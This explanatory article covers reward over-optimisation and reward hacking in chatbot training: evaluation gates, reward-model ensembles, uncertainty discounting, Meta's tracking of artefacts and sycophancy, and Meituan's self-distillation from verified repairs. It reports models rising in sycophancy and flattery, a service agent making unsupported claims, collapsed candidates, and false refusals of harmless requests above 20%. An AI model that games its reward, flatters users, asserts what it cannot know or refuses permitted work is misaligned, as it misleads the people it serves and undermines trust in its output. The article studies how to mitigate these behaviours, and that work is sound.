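An evaluation gate can only choose among the candidates that training produces. Suppose a gate passes 90% of candidates that are better than the deployed version and 10% of those that are worse. If 50 out of 100 candidates are worse, the gate releases 45 better ones and 5 worse ones, so 10% of releases are worse. If training drifts until 90 out of 100 are worse, the same gate releases 9 better ones and 9 worse ones, so half of releases are worse.

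The gate does equally well in both cases, because it improves the odds of a good release ninefold each time:

odds that a release is worse = odds that a candidate is worse · (share of worse candidates passed / share of better candidates passed).

To bring the share of worse releases back to 10%, the gate would have to pass only 1.1% of the worse candidates while still passing 90% of the better ones, which would take much larger tests. The developer could instead improve the training until half the candidates are better again. That would also save work, since the developer would train about two candidates instead of eleven for each real improvement released.

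Some fixes to training are simple, such as Cursor's penalty for broken tool calls. Wolf and colleagues reduced over-optimisation by pooling the comparisons from every round and restarting training from the original model. Other methods are meant to make the reward harder to exploit.

### Scoring with several reward models

A reward-model ensemble is a set of reward models that all score the same response. If one model overrates a response, the others will often score it lower, and the developer can treat the gap as a warning. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Thomas Coste, Usman Anwar, Robert Kirk and David Krueger compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

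Suppose five reward models score response A at 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and response B at 1.5, 1.6, 1.4, 1.5 and 5.0. B has the higher mean, 2.2 to 2.0, because of a single high score. A ranks higher by lowest score, 1.9 to 1.4, and by the mean minus half the variance, 2.0 to 1.2.

Coste and colleagues tested these rules using labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model, reversing a quarter of them in some runs to imitate disagreement among annotators. They trained five proxy reward models on the same labels with different random seeds, then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter chatbot against them. With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 responses, the two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

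In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) prevented the remaining over-optimisation without a notable loss of quality. A chatbot trained against a single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large (β = 0.2), and its final gold score was significantly lower. Most of the benefit came from the first four or five reward models.

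An ensemble helps only when its members make different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members sometimes made similar errors. Ensembles generalised better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. The five models in Coste and colleagues' experiment shared their pretraining, so they formed the less varied kind of ensemble.

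Shared mistakes are a particular problem with user feedback. If all five reward models learn from thumbs-up ratings to score flattery 0.5 too high, the mean and the lowest score both rise by 0.5 and the variance doesn't change, so none of the three rules would correct the error.

### Newer ways to discount a doubtful reward

Researchers have since worked out how the three rules are related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from one cautious score:

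cautious score = −β · ln(average of e^(−r/β)).

The average is over the rewards r that the response might deserve, such as the scores from an ensemble, and β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. The result approaches the mean when β is very large and the lowest score when β is close to zero. If the scores differ little compared with β, the result is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. The result is therefore more cautious when a weaker penalty lets the model move further.

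In the example above, the full formula gives response B a score of 1.7 at β = 1. The variance rule gave it 1.2, lower than the score from any of the five reward models, because the approximation is inaccurate when one score is so far from the rest.

A developer can also estimate uncertainty for each response and subtract it from the reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this in best-of-n sampling, with a penalty meant to lower the reward for responses unlike those the reward model scores reliably. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward both when members of an ensemble disagree and when human annotators disagree.

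Discounting rewards when raters disagree might slow the growth of sycophancy, since raters are often divided over whether a response should agree with the user. In the earlier example, 62% preferred agreement with a false statement, which gave agreement a reward lead of 0.5. If a discount halved that lead, training at β = 0.25 would still raise agreement from 20%, but to 40% instead of 65%.

Running five reward models also takes more computing power than running one. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less, such as one shared network with several small output layers, or LoRA ensembles, which add several small sets of extra weights to a shared network. It cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than separate output layers. Sharing more of the network saves computing power but probably makes the members' mistakes more alike.

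### Limiting the influence of user reactions

After V12 failed, Nie and colleagues kept using users' reactions to Meta's AI characters. They use the predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of a continued conversation to help rank examples for fine-tuning, but not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. In the ranking step, called rejection sampling, a model writes several responses to a prompt from user traffic. The highest-ranked response becomes a training example if its score exceeds a threshold.

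Ranking sampled responses by predicted user feedback limits the damage from a bad prediction because it can only select a response that a model has already written. If the team samples 16 responses per prompt, choosing the best one moves the output distribution at most 1.8 nats of KL divergence from the model that wrote them, however wrong the scores are. Reinforcement learning can move it much further because the model keeps shifting towards higher-scoring responses, including ones it would almost never have written before. Ranking still favours whatever users overrate, and this bias can accumulate if each version starts from the last.

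The choice of training prompts can also cause drift. Nie and colleagues found that selecting prompts with low average rewards, which were assumed to be the hard ones, gave role-play and romantic conversations four times their proper share. Longer conversations tended to score lower regardless of response quality. The team now prefers prompts where the scores of several responses differ widely, because the model can improve on those by choosing better responses.

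### Tracking habits in the training data

Nie and colleagues at Meta also track stylistic features, which they call artefacts, such as response length, the number of emojis and stock phrases like "I feel like". They compare these features between preferred and rejected responses, and between the examples that rejection sampling keeps and discards. If emojis are much more common in the preferred responses, a reward model may learn to reward them. The team then measures the same features in the chatbot's output after each stage of training to find out which stage increased them.

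Correcting the reward doesn't always stop the drift. In the experiment described earlier, emoji use more than doubled although the reward model couldn't see emojis. Hiding them removes any direct reward for using them, but also any penalty, so the reward doesn't discourage the chatbot from copying emojis from earlier turns. Nie and colleagues now clean the prompts too, but they don't report a parallel run with cleaned prompts, so it's unclear how much of the rise cleaning would prevent.

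They do report results for other habits. "OMG" appeared in 4.1% of responses and "mind blown" in 3.2%. Removing or thinning out such phrases in the fine-tuning data and the reinforcement-learning prompts reduced repetitive phrases by 60% in live traffic. Measures including a penalty for long responses reduced endless repetition by 58%. False refusals, where the model declines a harmless request, fell from over 20% to under 5% on user traffic, although they rose in some versions along the way.

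This kind of tracking takes little work, but someone has to think of the habit before it can be tracked. A program can easily count emojis, but a tendency to reassure people who are making a mistake is harder to track because the reassurance can be worded in many ways.

### Replacing the reward with verified repairs

Jiang and colleagues train Meituan's customer-service agent without a reward score. They start with a confirmed failure, find the decision that caused it, and train the model to decide differently at that point.

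The team first works out what caused a failure, a step called attribution. In a conversation from August 2026, a customer in Saudi Arabia had paid for a dessert order that was never confirmed. The agent looked up an order from another merchant, delivered three days earlier, and reported that it was complete. When the customer corrected it, the agent acknowledged the mistake but again showed the old order for confirmation. The agent had ignored what the customer said, but the tool that identifies orders had also returned the old one. In such cases, the team tries to replay the conversation, changing the model, the written policy or the tools one at a time. It holds back cases whose cause remains unclear.

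If the model made the first error, the team cuts the conversation off just before it. The later turns are poor training material because they respond to a situation that a correct decision would have avoided. If a tool made the first error, the team sends the case to engineers, even if the model also made mistakes afterwards.

An outside model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then writes the smallest change that would correct the decision, using only what the agent knew at the time. When the agent claimed without evidence that food was being prepared, the repair could remove the claim but could not insert a status that appeared later, since that would teach the agent to assert things it could not know. A separate verifier must accept each repair.

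The last step is self-distillation, in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself. The model being trained, called the student, writes a new response at the point where the conversation was cut. The teacher is a frozen copy of the same model that can also read the diagnosis, the policy and the repair. At each token, a word or part of a word, training compares the two models' probabilities and reduces the loss

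sum of q(v) · ln(q(v) / p(v)),

where q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and p(v) is the student's. The sum covers the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and counts as zero if it comes out negative.

Suppose the student's next word could be "check" or "prepared". The informed teacher gives "check" a probability of 80% and "prepared" 10%, while the student gives "check" 20% and "prepared" 70%. Both give a third word 10%. The loss is 0.91, and training moves the student towards "check". Where the extra information makes no difference, the two models assign the same probabilities and the loss is zero, so most of the student's behaviour stays the same.

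The student is not shown the repair and does not copy its wording. The teacher stays fixed during a round, and a copy of the newest version replaces it for the next. Each update therefore keeps the model close to the previous version, but nothing directly keeps the fifth version close to the first.

### What the repairs achieved

In the table, V0 is the model that Meituan first trained on conversations from its existing system, and V1 to V5 are the retrained versions. Satisfaction is the gap, in percentage points, between each version and GPT-5.4, the commercial model that served customers in the same weeks.

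| Version | Simulated cases passed | Conversations with a confirmed error | Satisfaction gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.0% | 6.42% | −4.6 |
| V1 | 93.1% | 4.35% | −8.0 |
| V2 | 94.6% | 4.72% | −4.9 |
| V3 | 95.3% | 4.47% | −3.1 |
| V4 | 95.2% | 4.11% | +0.3 |
| V5 | 94.1% | 1.97% | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 4.60% | – |

Nearly all the fall in confirmed errors came in the first and last rounds. Between V1 and V4 the rate fell by only 0.24 percentage points, or about one conversation in the 559 tested. Engineers also changed the software around the model between versions, so changes to the model may not explain the whole trend. This affects the satisfaction gap with GPT-5.4 less, because both models used the changed software, but neither of the last two leads over GPT-5.4 is statistically significant.

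V5's low error rate is probably partly due to luck. Jiang and colleagues trained four variants from V4, each with a different form of the loss, and chose the one with the best combined score on the same 559 cases. That choice doesn't explain the whole improvement, since all four variants had fewer confirmed errors (10 to 16) than V4 (about 23). The team warns that the four counts came from separate reviews, some of which had not passed final checks.

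Two better-known training methods, applied to the same repairs, produced the two collapsed candidates described earlier. Fine-tuning on the repaired text produced the one that made endless tool calls. DPO, which made each repair more likely relative to the original mistake, produced the one that immediately handed over to human staff. Jiang and colleagues blame the small dataset, which held 280 repairs in the self-distillation runs. Both methods train the model to reproduce fixed texts, and a few hundred texts do little to preserve the rest of its behaviour.

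This explanation is plausible because ordinary fine-tuning had worked for V0 with about fifty times as much data. But the comparison gave every method the same training budget, so it doesn't rule out that gentler settings or mixing in older data would have prevented the collapse.

### Whether the improvement is independent of the inspector

Meituan's method avoids a scalar reward, but it still depends on an outside frontier model to inspect conversations, trace failures to their causes and write repairs. Jiang and colleagues did not give these tasks to their own model because a model that diagnoses its own failures could reinforce its errors. The outside model is therefore independent of the one it judges, but training and testing still use the same inspection procedure.

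The error rate fell by 69% from V0 to V5, but it depends on the inspection procedure. The pass rate, which depends partly on a simulated order record, rose by only 1.1 points. The agent may have improved mainly in ways that don't affect the outcome of a case, such as avoiding unsupported claims, or it may have learned what this inspector looks for. Customer satisfaction also rose, which suggests real improvement because ratings played no part in training, but few customers left ratings.

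Human inspectors could help decide between these explanations by judging a sample of conversations from V0 and V5 without knowing which version wrote them. Jiang and colleagues have not yet reported how well their error rate agrees with human judgments in the languages the agent uses. The company also made all the measurements itself, so there is no independent check.

Replacing GPT-5.4 completely would cut the cost of serving each order by 70.5%, according to Jiang and colleagues. That figure excludes the cost of research and extra operations staff, and the listed costs don't include the outside model's round-the-clock inspections. The method also suits customer service unusually well, because wrong replies can be identified from written policies and order records. Developers of a general chatbot could use it for broken tool calls or false claims about a document, but much less easily for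 career or relationship advice.

### What caution gives up

A limit on optimisation can block real improvements along with false ones. Under the lowest-score rule, for example, a response that five reward models all score at 1.5 ranks above one that four score at 3 and the fifth at 1. If the fifth model is wrong, the rule rejects the better response. The stopping rule that Karwowski and colleagues derived had a similar drawback.

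The loss depends on which changes the limit restrains. A KL penalty restrains every change equally, whether or not the reward is reliable, while an ensemble mainly restrains changes on which its members disagree. This is probably why Coste and colleagues could use a much smaller penalty and still get a better chatbot. Their experiment kept the reward models fixed, so it doesn't show how large this advantage would be when a developer retrains them on fresh feedback.

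Restraint did not appear to slow Meta's progress. By the central estimates, the four versions before V12 raised engagement depth by an average of 6.7%, and the three after it raised it by an average of 11.9%. The later average is about 10.7% if V13's gain excludes the recovery from V12's loss. The average gain in engagement breadth rose from 2.0% to 3.8%. But the comparison includes only three later versions, and other parts of the product and training also changed. Engagement is also a proxy, so these figures can't show whether users were better or worse off.

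*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that holding a reasoning model close to its reference while training on old data can make it less safe when it later trains on its own new responses. Developers often assume the opposite. The finding applies when the reward hacking comes from responses unlike those the reward model learned from. A developer who trains cautiously on last month's logs would therefore still need limits when the model trains on new responses.

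The benefit of cautious training also depends on the gate. Suppose aggressive training makes each candidate 4 points better or worse, and 30% are better. With the gate from the start of this section, which passes 90% of better candidates and 10% of worse ones, the average gain is 0.8 points per candidate trained. If cautious training halves the size of each change but 70% of candidates are better, the average gain rises to 1.2 points. If only 40% are better, the average gain is 0.6 points, less than with aggressive training. To estimate the share of better candidates, a developer would have to retest a sample of past candidates more thoroughly than the gate did, including some that it rejected.
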